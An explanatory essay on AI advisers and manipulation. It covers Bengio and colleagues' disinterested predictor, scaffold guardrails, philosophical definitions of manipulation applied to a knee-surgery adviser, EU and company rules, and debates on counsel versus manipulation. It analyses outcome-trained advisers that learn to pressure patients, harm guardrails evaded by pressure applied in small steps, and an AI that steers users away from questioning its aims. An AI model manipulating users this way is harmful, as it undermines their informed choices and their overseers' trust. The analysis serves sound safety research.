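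*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a predictor that may take its own influence into account but is never rewarded for that influence in training. It estimates how probable a statement is given a fixed collection of data. The data separate observed facts from things people have said, so "a website claims that the earth is flat" counts as evidence about the website. This separation is meant to stop the predictor from imitating human speakers and their goals.

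In consequence-invariant training, no step may reward, penalise or select a predictor because of what happens when people use its answers. For example, developers cannot choose between two saved versions by checking which had the smaller error after release. They may still add what they later observe following an answer to a future predictor's training data, treating it like a record of any other event.

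The predictor can still answer questions about its own effects. Separate software, called a scaffold, decides what to release. For each candidate probability, the scaffold can ask the predictor what would happen if users saw it, and then look for one that satisfies

q = Q(y | x, do(release q))

Q is the predictor's estimate that y is true given the context x, and "do" means that the scaffold sets the released number. In the mild case, the predictor estimates a recovery rate of 0.8 if the scaffold releases 1.0 and 0.6 if it releases 0.6, so the scaffold releases 0.6, which matches the estimate. Releasing 1.0 would reduce the squared error, but no part of training rewards that reduction.

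Bengio and colleagues' formal test for consequence-invariance swaps possible futures that the past gives no reason to tell apart, and requires training to treat predictors the same way after the swap. In one example, a marker moves one step left or right along a line. If the forecast chance of a step to the right is between a quarter and three-quarters, it becomes the actual chance, so every forecast in that range is accurate. A predictor steering the marker towards +5 would forecast a likely step to the right at both −3 and +3. Mirror symmetry rules this out, because any push to the right at +3 requires an equal push to the left at −3. But the symmetry allows a pull towards zero from both sides, so it doesn't exclude every kind of steering, as they acknowledge.

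They also bound the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one whose use would raise the odds of some specified harm beyond a set limit. The bound is the product of two numbers. The first is the largest share of dangerous predictors, before training, among those that fit the data about equally well. The second is the largest factor by which training could multiply such a share. They argue that both are small, since serious harm would take many coordinated errors and nothing in training rewards the coordination. Neither number can be computed directly in practice. The paper sets out requirements and arguments for a design, but nobody has yet shown that a trained system meets the requirements.

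### When several answers would come true

The equation for q can have more than one solution, as in the bank example. Bengio and colleagues let the scaffold choose among the solutions by explicit criteria that outsiders can audit, such as the lowest predicted risk of harm. Heitzig considers any such choice risky, because a capable system could learn to skew the choice towards outcomes it favours. He accepts that answers influence people, which is why people ask for them, but tries to remove the choice between solutions.

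His example is a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed, knowing that investors will read the answer. Announcing 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 would in each case make the number come true. Heitzig's oracle reports a set of probabilities instead of picking one. The founder might then believe only part of the set, such as its hopeful end. He therefore requires that, whichever part she adopts, the resulting probability is in the set, and that the set contains nothing else:

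C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }

C is the set the oracle reports, C′ is any part of it, and f(C′) is the chance of success if she acts on that part. A theorem guarantees that such sets exist and that one of them lies inside all the others. The oracle reports that smallest set. If the answer doesn't influence the outcome, the set contains only a single number.

Under some further assumptions, the smallest interval runs from the probability without any forecast to the self-consistent value that one would reach by starting there and asking repeatedly. For the user with the mild injury, that would be 0.5 to 0.6.

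In the startup example, Heitzig assumes a 0.4 chance of success if the oracle gives no answer. The smallest set then runs from 0.10 to about 0.26, with isolated points up to 0.40. It leaves out 0.8 and 0.9 because a founder who starts at 0.4 drifts towards the pessimistic answer. A variant that includes every self-fulfilling value gives 0.10 to 0.90, from which she learns very little. Somebody still has to choose between the variants, although they can do so in advance and without knowing whose startup it is. The oracle also has to estimate how people would react to reports that it never makes, and no outcome will confirm those estimates.

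The rule also doesn't remove the adviser's influence. A founder who reads "0.10 to 0.26" may give up on a company that could have had a 90% chance of success. The adviser didn't choose the message for its effect on her, but she might have preferred an adviser that did.

### What a disinterested adviser cannot learn

If a system is to have no stake in results, its training can't reward it for what happens when people follow its advice. The counterfactual oracle gets no reward when somebody reads its answer, so it learns only from cases where nobody received advice. The LawZero design is less strict, because records of what happened to advised patients can enter the next dataset. A later predictor could learn from them that patients who received a certain explanation kept up their exercises for longer. But no training step would use those patients' better results as a reason to make that explanation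 more common.

An adviser trained on outcomes might find a helpful explanation that nobody had thought of, because it worked. With a disinterested predictor, somebody has to think of the explanation and ask the predictor what effect it would have. Using such a predictor therefore gives up the main benefit Silver and Sutton hoped for, the discovery of strategies that experts would have rated poorly, but it also removes this route to discovering manipulative strategies.

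Much useful advice doesn't need this kind of learning. The Texas clinic's knee tool, for example, learned from the records of earlier patients. But comparing outcomes in those records can be misleading, because patients who chose surgery may differ from those who chose physiotherapy in ways that also affect recovery.

### Using an honest predictor to choose advice

A developer who wants both honesty and results could leave the predictor unchanged and build the goal into the scaffold. The scaffold would write several candidate messages, use the predictor to estimate the average pain score after each, and send the one with the highest estimate. For the four messages in the earlier table, an accurate predictor would return the expected rewards listed there, so the scaffold would send the message that combines pressure with a hint to score high.

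The predictor in this system is honest and has no stake in the outcome, but the system as a whole steers just as an adviser trained on outcomes would, without needing trial and error to learn how. A more accurate predictor makes the system better at steering. Bengio and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover such a case. They state that a system built around their predictor may be agentic even if the predictor is not, and leave the safety of agentic scaffolds to future work. *AI Safety* (2026) likewise treats the predictor as one component that needs independent verification and operational controls around it.

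The design still has an advantage over training on outcomes. The instruction to maximise the pain score is written in a program that an auditor can read and a developer can change without retraining the model. In an adviser trained on outcomes, any similar tendency would be somewhere in the model's parameters.

Bengio and colleagues also include a guardrail. Before the scaffold releases an answer, the predictor estimates how much releasing it would raise the odds of a specified harm compared with saying nothing. If the increase reaches a threshold, the scaffold withholds the answer. The developer could define the harm as "the patient has an operation that is worse for them than physiotherapy". Suppose patient A, the parent with the small child, would choose surgery with a probability of 0.3 if the adviser said nothing. An answer that pressures the patient raises this to 0.9, which multiplies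 the odds by 21, so a reasonable threshold would block that answer.

The same guardrail would let the adviser put the same pressure on patient B, who benefits from surgery. It would also let through the hint to score high, which changes nobody's treatment. A broader definition, such as "the patient has surgery", would catch the pressure on B but also block frank advice that led B to the same choice. A guardrail that reacts only when the odds double would also miss pressure applied in small steps. It would pass each of ten messages that multiply the odds by 1.36, although together they have about the same effect as the single pressing message. Bengio and colleagues recognise that individually acceptable answers can add up, and require a separate check on the whole series.

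Experiments with ordinary AI models also suggest that good predictions don't automatically make a larger system safer. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026), AI agents received another model's forecasts of what their actions would lead to. In a comparison of two forecasting models, just showing the agent either model's forecasts made it less safe. Using the forecasts to constrain the agent made it safer, but it completed fewer tasks. On one benchmark, agents that consulted the forecasts changed their action about nine times in ten, yet the rate of safety improvement never exceeded 20%. These agents carried out tasks rather than advising anyone, and their forecasters were not trained the way LawZero proposes.

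For an adviser, the guardrail depends above all on how the developer describes the harm. The predictor can estimate the probability of almost anything a developer can put into words, including that a message will manipulate its reader, but the developer first has to define manipulation.

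## Philosophical accounts of manipulation applied to an AI adviser

Philosophers agree on many examples of manipulation, such as guilt trips and gaslighting (making people doubt their own judgement), but not on a definition. They mostly agree that manipulation differs from rational persuasion, which offers reasons a person can weigh, and from coercion, which leaves a person only one acceptable option. They dispute which of the many influences in between are manipulative, and why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), last revised in March 2026, sorts most accounts into three groups, which treat manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure.

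### Five messages about a knee

The user with chronic knee pain has still not chosen a treatment. As before, surgery leads to an average score of 70 and physiotherapy to 60, but surgery also means six weeks without lifting anything heavy. Suppose for now that a human adviser writes the messages. She would like the user to choose surgery, and she knows what her messages include and leave out.

- Plain evidence: she gives both averages, explains how much results vary, and mentions the six weeks.
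- One-sided selection: she gives the ten-point difference and several other true facts in favour of surgery, and leaves out the six weeks.
- Patient story: she tells the true and vivid story of a woman who danced at her daughter's wedding four months after the operation. The woman did about as well as most surgical patients.
- Open fear appeal: because the facts have not moved the patient, she announces that she is going to frighten them. She then describes at length how an untreated knee can leave someone housebound, which happens, but rarely.
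- Nagging: she asks every morning whether the patient has booked the operation, although the patient has twice said no.

The table shows which messages count as manipulation under five leading accounts. The philosophers who proposed these accounts did not discuss the knee case, so the verdicts come from applying their definitions to it.

| Manipulation as | Plain evidence | One-sided selection | Patient story | Open fear appeal | Nagging |
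|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | No | Yes | Depends | No | No |
| Trickery | No | Yes | Depends | Yes | No |
| Pressure | No | No | No | Mostly no | Yes |
| Failure to track reasons | No | Yes | Depends | Yes | Yes |
| Indifference to revealing reasons | Depends | Depends | Depends | Yes | Yes |

### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulating people as "intentionally and covertly influencing their decision-making" by exploiting their vulnerabilities as decision-makers. An influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting the decision. The definition works best for influence that exploits mental shortcuts. Some evidence suggests that patients choose an operation more often when they hear that 90% survive it than when they hear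 that 10% die. A surgeon who exploits this can change a patient's choice without saying anything false, and a patient who finds out later will feel manipulated.

The one-sided selection fits the definition because patients can't see the facts the adviser left out. Whether the story fits is less clear, since some patients will notice how strongly it affects them and others won't.

The main difficulty is manipulation that is done openly. Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* collects several examples from other philosophers. In one, by Anne Barnhill, a father keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be "sick with fear" if she visits New York. He knows this will make her feel guilty, and she cancels the trip. In another, by Moti Gorin, two candidates are competing for a promotion, and one is a recovering alcoholic. The other, without hiding his aim, drinks in front of her and offers her drinks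 until she relapses.

Susser and colleagues reply that people who tempt or guilt others openly have usually tried to hide what they are doing and failed. Once the target knows, the influence becomes one more thing to take into account. The reply is fair for the open fear appeal, because a patient who has been warned can discount the fear. It is weaker for nagging, because knowing that the question will come again tomorrow doesn't make it less wearing.

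Klenk also objects that if manipulation has to be hidden, a buyer who sees through a salesman's trick stops it from being manipulation, so avoiding manipulation becomes partly the victim's job. An AI company could exploit this definition by putting a notice above every message saying that the text is designed to persuade.

### Faulty beliefs, feelings and attention

Deception gives a person a false belief. In 1996 Robert Noggle extended this idea, defining manipulation as the attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if too much of it goes to something that matters less for the choice. On Claudia Mills's account, a manipulator offers bad reasons disguised as good ones, knowing that they are bad. The model case in the Stanford Encyclopedia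 of Philosophy is Shakespeare's Iago, who leads Othello into false beliefs and unwarranted suspicions.

The one-sided selection contains no false sentence but leaves the patient with a false picture of what surgery involves. Carroll and colleagues give a clearer example, in which someone keeps a person off a plane by telling them about recent crashes, all of them real. The fear appeal fails on emotion and attention because it leaves the patient more afraid of being housebound than the risk warrants, and announcing the tactic in advance doesn't change that. The story raises about the right amount of hope, since the woman is typical, but a page about dancing may keep the patient from thinking about a small child who needs lifting.

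Supporters of this approach disagree about whose standard counts. Mills and Noggle's early work use the influencer's own. The father in Barnhill's example thinks his daughter ought to feel guilty, so by his own standard he isn't leading her astray. Barnhill's definition instead depends on whether the influence makes the person fall short of the ideals, in ways that are typically not in that person's interest, whatever the influencer believes. The difference matters for an AI adviser, which may have no opinion on what a patient ought to feel.

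Nagging is the standard counterexample to the view that manipulation works by inducing mistakes. A nagged patient has no false beliefs or inappropriate feelings, since even the irritation is appropriate. Noggle answers in a 2025 book that pressure works through weakness of will, and that people who give in to it make a mistake by acting against their own better judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether this will convince people. One reason for doubt is that a patient might sensibly give in to get some peace.

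### Pressure short of coercion

Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King discussed a case close to the knee example in their 1986 history of informed consent. A doctor makes clear that he or she will be upset if the patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced it's the best course but takes it anyway, for the sake of the relationship. The patient could have refused, but it would have been awkward. In their view, manipulation lies between persuasion, which involves no pressure, and coercion, which involves so much that nobody could reasonably expect the person to refuse.

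Nagging fits well. The open fear appeal mostly doesn't, because the danger comes from the knee and the adviser adds no cost of her own to a refusal. (Michael Kligman and Charles Culver have a wider version, about calculated pressure on whatever is manipulable in a person's motives, and it would probably catch the fear appeal too.)

The one-sided selection is a counterexample to the pressure account, because it puts no pressure on anybody. Most supporters accept this and claim only that pressure is one kind of manipulation among others. Joel Rudinow had already combined the two ideas in 1978, when he defined manipulation as deception or playing on a supposed weakness. A definition with two alternatives covers both the nagging and the one-sided selection, but it doesn't explain what they have in common, so it offers little guidance on a technique that fits neither alternative. This is a practical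 worry with AI, because training that keeps whatever works may produce kinds of manipulation that philosophers haven't listed.

Rudinow also described a man who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward and pretends to be suicidal in front of a police officer. The officer believes him. The psychiatrist doesn't, but hospital rules force her to admit him. The man seems to have manipulated her as well, although he changed none of her beliefs. An adviser that gets a surgeon's office to book an operation steers events in a similar way. The definitions in the table fit such a case badly because they mostly concern what happens in the target's mind.

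### Influence that ignores the person's reasons

Gorin later defined manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. Massimo Renzo holds that a manipulator intentionally interferes with people's efforts to respond to their reasons. As a result, these people either don't do what they have reason to do or do it for the wrong reason.

The appeal of Renzo's definition is easy to see with patient A, who is better off with physiotherapy, and patient B, who is better off with surgery. An adviser who presses both towards surgery in the same words ignores this difference. B ends up with the right treatment, but not because of anything that makes it right for B, so by this definition the adviser has manipulated both. Nagging also counts as manipulation, since the tenth reminder contains no reason that the first one lacked. Reminding somebody who has chosen surgery but keeps forgetting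 to book it would not be manipulative in this way.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that "reasons" can mean objective, subjective, moral or prudential reasons, among others. Suppose a patient believes that recovery from an operation takes three months when it really takes six weeks. The patient's belief gives them a good subjective reason to refuse the operation, even though the facts may give them a good objective reason to have it.

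One way to settle which reasons count is to describe the conditions under which the person would be choosing well. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, calls a statement manipulative if it leads people away from the choices they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions. He wants to hold AI systems to this standard, although it is stricter than the one we ordinarily apply to each other. In the knee example, "semi-ideal" could naturally be taken to mean that the patient knows the relevant facts and has time to think. Pressing A towards surgery then counts as manipulation, but pressing B doesn't, because B would have endorsed the operation anyway. Tarsney and Renzo disagree about B. Tarsney's test is harder to apply when a message changes what the patient wants.

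### Indifference to revealing reasons

Klenk looks at how the influencer chose the method. On his definition, M acts manipulatively towards S if and only if

(a) M aims for S to do, think or feel something by means of some method, and

(b) M disregards whether that method reveals to S the reasons S may have for it.

On this account, roughly, a manipulator would have used the same method even if it had shown the other person no reasons. The influence need not be hidden, false or unpleasant. The best example, from Klenk (2024) in *Rethinking Manipulation*, is a politician, borrowed from Gorin, who gives voters rational arguments only because she thinks they will win the election. She is hard to classify as a manipulator under the other accounts because her message may be faultless. Klenk classifies her as one because she cares only about whether her arguments work.

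The verdicts therefore depend on why the adviser chose the message. Presenting the plain evidence is not manipulative if she wanted the patient to see the reasons for and against surgery, but it is if she chose it because this patient, a retired engineer, is swayed only by numbers. The one-sided selection exposes a gap in condition (b), which mentions only reasons for what M wants, because the selection does reveal reasons for surgery. *Liberty, Manipulation, and Algorithmic Transparency* (Klenk, 2024) closes this gap by setting the ideal of revealing reasons both for and against.

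Parents are the obvious counterexample to Klenk's account of manipulation. They often get small children to do things by whatever means work, because the children can't yet follow the reasons, and few people would call that manipulation. Klenk does, but he adds that it is often permissible, so his term covers more than wrongful influence.

### Messages that training selected

In an outcome-trained system, which has no human adviser with wishes about surgery, messages that press for surgery can become common because they score higher, even if nobody wants this to happen.

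Many of the definitions then no longer apply. Susser and colleagues and Renzo require the influence to be intentional. Gorin requires a deliberate failure, Noggle's early version requires an attempt, and Mills requires a manipulator who knows that the reasons are bad. If these definitions are taken literally, a "yes" in the table becomes a "no", although the patient reads the same words. Barnhill's and Tarsney's definitions are the easiest to apply because they concern the effect on the person being influenced.

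The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers an algorithm that tries out variations of an app and keeps those that increase some behaviour, and it describes several possible responses. One is to insist that manipulation requires intention and conclude that the algorithm doesn't manipulate, though it still influences its users in the same way. Another is to drop the requirement of intention, but then accidents would count as manipulation, such as when an adviser once leaves out the six weeks through a random error. Some philosophers call the algorithm's influence "manipulation-like", or manipulation in a looser sense, but this is mostly a choice of terminology.

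Some accounts of manipulation require less than full intention. Marcia Baron thinks it is enough to aim at getting people to do what one wants and be reckless about how. Kate Manne gives the example of Joan, who buys extravagant presents for relatives she feels neglected by. The presents make them feel guilty, though Joan doesn't consciously intend this. If Joan is manipulating them, as seems plausible, manipulation doesn't require a conscious plan. Baron's account covers a developer who wants higher pain scores and never checks how the messages achieve them, but not one who checks carefully and still misses some messages that pressure patients.

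Klenk uses function instead of intention to decide whether an influence is accidental. An influence is not accidental if its effect explains why it is there. A website that makes subscriptions hard to cancel has the function of keeping customers locked in, and this explains the design even if no single person at the company intended it. Training provides the same kind of explanation for the pressing message, which is common because it raised scores. The random slip has no such explanation, so the functional reading excludes it.

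### Why indifference fits outcome rewards

Klenk's definition closely describes outcome training if function replaces intention. Condition (a) holds because training keeps messages for their effect on the patient's choices and scores. Condition (b) holds because a pain score doesn't record whether the patient learned of a reason. A message that browbeats the patient is rewarded as much as one that explains, if it works equally well. Klenk makes a similar point about YouTube's "watch next" recommendations. The system optimises for a goal, and it selects an extremist video regardless of whether the video shows viewers any reason to watch it.

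As a first test, he suggests comparing the chosen method with the one somebody would have chosen to reveal reasons. At the clinic described earlier, with both kinds of patients, the patients would get frank advice if the method were chosen to reveal reasons, but they get pressure when it is chosen for the score.

But in a clinic whose patients ignore pressure, frank advice scores best, so training selects it, and patients receive word for word what a good doctor would have written. On Klenk's definition, the adviser is still manipulating them, for the same reason as the politician. Every message that a purely outcome-trained system selects would be manipulative, including plain evidence, so the definition doesn't help a developer choose among those messages. Klenk concedes the general problem, calling it a key challenge to recognise manipulative behaviour without classing too much of generative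 AI as manipulative.

Klenk has a partial answer in his reply to Franke, who worried that campaigns against manipulation could lead to overbearing regulation. Klenk replies that his view defines manipulation but leaves open whether a given case is permissible. An explanation that a company gives for the wrong reasons may still inform people well, and anyone who wants to restrict it needs a further ethical argument. This position is consistent, but the developer wanted to know which messages to block, and the definition does not settle that.

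It is more useful as a warning about the training process. The adviser at the second clinic gives good advice only as long as good advice scores best. If next year's patients are more trusting, further training will move it towards pressuring them, and nothing in the reward prevents this. Inspecting this year's messages wouldn't reveal the problem, because those messages are fine.

Developers also rarely train real systems on a single score. If raters have rewarded complete explanations too, training selected a message partly because it reveals reasons. For Klenk an action either is manipulative or isn't, but he doesn't say how large a part revealing reasons must play for the message not to be manipulative.

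### Good results as an excuse

The obvious defence of an outcome-trained adviser is that its patients got better. On this view, the pressure does not wrong Patient B, who gains six points from it.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few if any philosophers hold that manipulation is wrong only when it harms its target. Suppose Tonya has left an abusive partner and is tempted to go back, and a friend manipulates her into staying away. Many people would say the friend did right on balance, but that it would have been better to find another way. Renzo's explanation is that such a friend cares about Tonya's happiness but doesn't treat her as free to decide whether and how to pursue her own goals. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, warns that a system with a good aim, such as encouraging healthier behaviour, may still use manipulative means.

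Some philosophers find manipulation less objectionable. Sarah Buss argues that it usually leaves people to make their own choices and that much of it is benign or even valuable, as in courtship. In a 2025 book, Shlomo Cohen argues that manipulation is not even typically bad, because much of it smooths over awkwardness between people. These arguments are more convincing for small influences among people who know each other than for a service that presses thousands of strangers to have an operation.

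A simpler weakness of the defence in the knee example is that the pressure gave patient B no benefit beyond what honest advice would have given. The frank account of both treatments moved B towards surgery just as strongly as pressure did, and it did not move patient A. The defence would be stronger where frank advice fails, for instance with a patient who agrees that exercise is worth it but never starts.

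### Four things to measure

Carroll and colleagues try to describe manipulation by AI systems in terms of incentives, intent, covertness and harm, without assuming a human-like mind. The earlier causal diagram shows the incentive.

One account of manipulation by AI systems uses a weaker notion of intent than human purpose. A system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner propose that a system intended an action if it performed the action, had alternatives, and rated none of them higher by its own goals and model of the world. This is hard to apply to a language model, because its goals and model of the world are not written down anywhere an auditor could look. A proposal by Kenton and colleagues requires less access to the system. It defines agents roughly as systems that would change their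 behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A developer could try something similar with the knee adviser by retraining it on pain scores taken at six weeks, when surgical patients are still sore. If the adviser then pressed patients towards physiotherapy instead of surgery, it had been pressing them to improve the score. This test would give better evidence about the training than about any one finished model.

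Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Asking them about it is unreliable, because they may misunderstand how the system works and because the question itself encourages them to say yes. Researchers could instead measure how poorly users understand the system, but almost every chatbot would then count as covert. Carroll and colleagues still consider covertness a likely requirement for manipulation. They argue that people who know about an influence are being persuaded if they agree to it and coerced if they don't. The nagged patient fits neither description, because the patient knows about the nagging and hasn't agreed to it but can still say no.

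One can measure harm by comparing how patients fared with how they would have fared without the message. This requires a baseline, which could be no adviser, a leaflet or a rival chatbot, and each would give a different answer. It also requires a judgement about which changes in a person are for the worse. Some researchers avoid that judgement by treating all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues object that a program that chooses the order of maths exercises is useful only if it changes what pupils believe.

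The four features (incentive, intent, covertness and harm) are not presented as a definition of manipulation, and each has gaps. If intent were not required, a harmful message that appeared once in training and then disappeared would count as manipulation. The knee adviser has much the same incentive to send any of the five messages, since each can change the choice of treatment. The one-sided selection is the covert message, and harm depends on whether the reader is patient A or patient B. A developer who measured only one feature could therefore easily approve a message that would have been flagged by measuring another.

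### Three current rules

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only if the objective "or the effect" is to distort people's behaviour materially by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. This must also lead them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and cause "significant harm" or be reasonably likely to.

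Subliminal techniques are an extreme form of hidden influence and deceptive ones are trickery, but the EU AI Act does not define "manipulative". *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), a research proposal written before the law was final, would have defined deception as an intentional act by an AI system. The adopted text relies less on intention, because a distorting effect is enough, but the word "purposefully" suggests that intention still matters. A lawyer could argue that training which keeps a message for its effect has no purpose. Klenk's functional reading would answer this argument well.

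Of the five messages, the one-sided selection is the most likely to fall under Article 5, if it leads patient A to have an operation that A would otherwise have refused. A case against the nagging would be harder to make because the nagged patient remains well informed. Pressure on patient B causes no harm, so it falls outside the ban regardless of how Renzo would judge it.

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Honesty and transparency count against the one-sided selection, and human agency counts against wearing down a patient who has said no. Under faithfulness, which OpenAI treats as the foundation, models should serve what people value, within limits that the company sets. This may protect patient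 A better than a definition of manipulation would, because A values being able to lift the child, which the pain score doesn't measure. In the February 2025 version, OpenAI told models never to steer users "in pursuit of an agenda of its own". That wording raises the problem of intention again, because training on pain scores favours surgery but hardly gives the adviser an agenda.

The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 comes close to providing a test for single messages. Claude may appeal to people's emotions or self-interest only where the appeal is "accurate and relevant", and it may not use techniques that "exploit psychological weaknesses". The patient story passes if the woman is typical and the patient cares about the same things she did. The open fear appeal fails because it dwells on a rare outcome as if it were likely. The one-sided selection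 also fails, because the constitution counts selective emphasis that creates a false impression as deception. The constitution treats influence that Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing as a sign that something has gone wrong, but it does not define manipulation by hiddenness. Nagging is again the hard case, because it is open and accurate, and it is unclear whether tiredness counts as a psychological weakness.

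Article 5 and these passages of the constitution judge a technique by how it works on people or by what it leads to. Presenting plain evidence is acceptable under both, regardless of why training kept that technique. A company could therefore satisfy both today with an adviser whose reward would favour switching from plain evidence to pressure as soon as pressure worked better.

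## When advice changes what a person wants

In the knee example, pressure towards surgery was bad for patient A by A's own valuations. But some decisions change a person's valuations. Suppose a lawyer asks an adviser whether to leave her firm and train as a nurse. Today she rates law at 60 and nursing at 45. If she became a nurse, she would come to care more about looking after people and less about money and status, and would then rate nursing at 80 and law at 30.

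Suppose a woman is deciding whether to leave her job and become a nurse. "Help people get what they want" gives an adviser no fixed standard for this decision, because her present wants favor staying while the wants she would have as a nurse favor leaving. She may say afterwards that the adviser gave her what she wanted, whichever choice it led her to. An adviser rewarded for her satisfaction a year later can raise its score by finding work that suits her, or by changing her until she is content with whatever work she has.

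### Counsel and manipulation

Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, argues that nobody has found a sharp boundary between good ways of changing what people want, which we call counsel, and bad ways, which we call manipulation. He currently guesses that no useful boundary exists. He is looking for a definition precise enough to build into the motives of a future AI far more capable than people, and he leaves today's language models aside.

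Byrnes traces the everyday distinction between legitimate influence and manipulation to ideas about free will. People tend to think their wants start within themselves, uncaused. If someone lies to you about what a button does and you press it, the act seems to come from the liar's will rather than yours. Byrnes thinks this picture is incoherent because every want has causes. The lawyer's wish to stay may come from her parents, her student debt and her friends at the firm, and the adviser's message is one more cause. An AI that could trace all these causes would find no point where her free will began the chain, so the better it understood her, the less the idea of manipulation would restrain it.

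We also call influence "counsel" when we approve of it and "manipulation" when we don't, so an AI with a goal of its own could push people towards that goal and classify the pushing as helpful advice.

One commenter objected that deception, at least, can be defined without mentioning free will. On this definition, one party tells another falsehoods or partial truths that predictably cause false beliefs, and the other acts on those beliefs to the first party's advantage. Byrnes answered that his points about free will are only background, and that his main argument is that the alternatives fail. That seems right, since a concept with confused origins can still refer to something real. The commenter's definition covers the case where the adviser misleads the lawyer about nurses' pay, but not the case where she hears nothing misleading and simply comes to care less about pay.

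### What she would have wanted without the adviser

In 2024 the AI safety writer Max Harms suggested, as a stopgap, penalizing the AI for any difference between a person's values and what those values would have been had the AI done nothing. Harms admitted that this would discourage even a harmless talk about the history of philosophy. Byrnes objected that plain facts also change what people want.

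Harms replied that he meant ends, not plans. When he learned on his drive home that an accident had closed the road, he took a detour. His plan changed, but he still wanted to get home. By his standard, an AI may tell you that a shop is closed, but it may not change how much you care about pigs by telling you intense stories about their suffering. Byrnes conceded that he might have overstated his objection, but he still has no good idea how to train such an abstract distinction into the kind of AI he studies.

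The distinction helps with much of the lawyer's case. The adviser may tell her what the training costs, but it must not keep showing her stories about patients until she cares more about the sick. Her interest in status is harder to classify, because she may not know whether she wants it for its own sake or because she thinks it will win her father's respect. In the first case, the adviser must leave the desire alone. In the second, it may tell her that status won't win his respect.

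The baseline can also be bad. If the partners at her firm would have worn her down until she cared only about the firm, an adviser held to this standard would have to let that happen.

### What she would conclude after ideal reflection

Another standard is what the lawyer would conclude on her own, with unlimited time and in good circumstances. The adviser counsels her if it moves her towards that conclusion and manipulates her if it moves her away. Byrnes thinks this is worth considering but doubts that the result of this reflection is well defined. Someone with infinite time might go mad, and he asks how many people would end up with true beliefs. An AI that served the lawyer's ideal conclusion might also stop deferring to what she says today.

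A career choice may also be what the philosopher Ruth Chang calls a hard choice, in which the options are on a par and the person makes one of them worth choosing by deciding for it. Lang (2025) uses this idea in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, a paper on personalised AI advisers. If law and nursing are on a par for the lawyer, no amount of reflection will show which is the right choice.

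A commenter on Byrnes's post described a proposal in which the AI considers all the future selves its possible actions could produce, rather than a single ideal self, and acts only if those selves, taken together, like the action. Suppose it could offer the lawyer a series of experiences that shift her by half a point, then a quarter, then an eighth, and so on, each equally likely to pull her towards nursing or towards the law. Her possible future selves are spread evenly from one point below her present position to one point above it, and most ways of combining them leave her where she is. If the only experience available is instead a day on a hospital ward that would move her a full point towards nursing, giving equal weight to going and not going moves her half a point. Different weights would give a different result, and somebody has to choose them.

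### An adviser that doesn't aim at her wants

The adviser could instead give the lawyer relevant information without trying to influence what she ends up wanting. Her wants might still change, but nobody would have chosen the information to change them in a particular direction. Byrnes says this approach fits everyday intuitions well and has a lot in its favor.

He rejects it because he wants future AI systems to work out important and surprising truths and explain them to people, and he doubts that a system could explain something novel and unintuitive "without caring whether the person winds up understanding it". A good teacher notices where the pupil is confused and tries another approach. In doing so, the teacher is optimising what the pupil believes, which is hard to separate from what the pupil wants.

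A commenter suggested that the AI should make sure people fully understand the evidence and arguments, without trying to affect what they then conclude. In the lawyer's case, the adviser could keep explaining until she could describe a night shift, the loss of income and the best case for each career, but her choice would not affect its reward.

This answers much of Byrnes's objection, because caring whether she understands the case for nursing is different from caring whether she becomes a nurse. But the adviser still chooses which subjects to explain. If it spent an hour making sure she understood burnout among lawyers, it could greatly influence her decision without stating a conclusion. Another commenter pointed out that a sincere conspiracy theorist also wants people to understand, so the method is only as good as the adviser's grasp of the subject.

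### Leaving the line to the user

Perhaps the lawyer can judge for herself what counts as manipulation. One participant in the discussion of Byrnes's post proposed telling the AI not to do anything you would consider manipulative, and to report borderline cases for you to decide. Under this proposal, people would get a future they liked a great deal, even if no theory identified it as the best.

Another participant replied with the example of an AI that also likes pink ponies. It would search the messages that the user wouldn't call manipulation for the ones that led to the most ponies. The user might approve each step but, looking on from outside, would call the whole process severe manipulation. The first participant answered that an honest AI gives the user repeated chances to object, and that anyone who still ends up wanting ponies must really like them. The second replied that the AI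 could also steer the user away from asking, and added that the ponies stand for positive feedback from humans, which makes the case similar to an adviser trained on satisfaction scores. The first participant's answer assumes that the AI cares more about the instruction than about the ponies, but a reward based only on the score gives it no reason to.

*The limits of corrigibility* (2018), a post about AI that helps users while keeping them in control, discusses some of the same issues. In its main example, a billionaire asks his valet to teach him what makes a good charity. The valet could stress low administrative costs, animal welfare or the needs of the billionaire's own community. Any of these would fit the billionaire's vague present values, but each would leave him with different values.

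The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that a user can ask the AI what it is trying to achieve. If it says "To get you to believe X", the user can tell it to stop, and an AI that hid its aim would have to keep up an elaborate set of lies. He would have the AI serve the user as they are now. Another commenter objected that the AI could then change what it is supposed to serve, because its advice can change what the user wants. Even an honest adviser that slightly overrated certain kinds of argument could lead the lawyer to a wrong conclusion with her consent at every step. Christiano accepts that risk. He wants an AI that changes people's values only in the way they want, and doesn't expect it to prevent every moral error.

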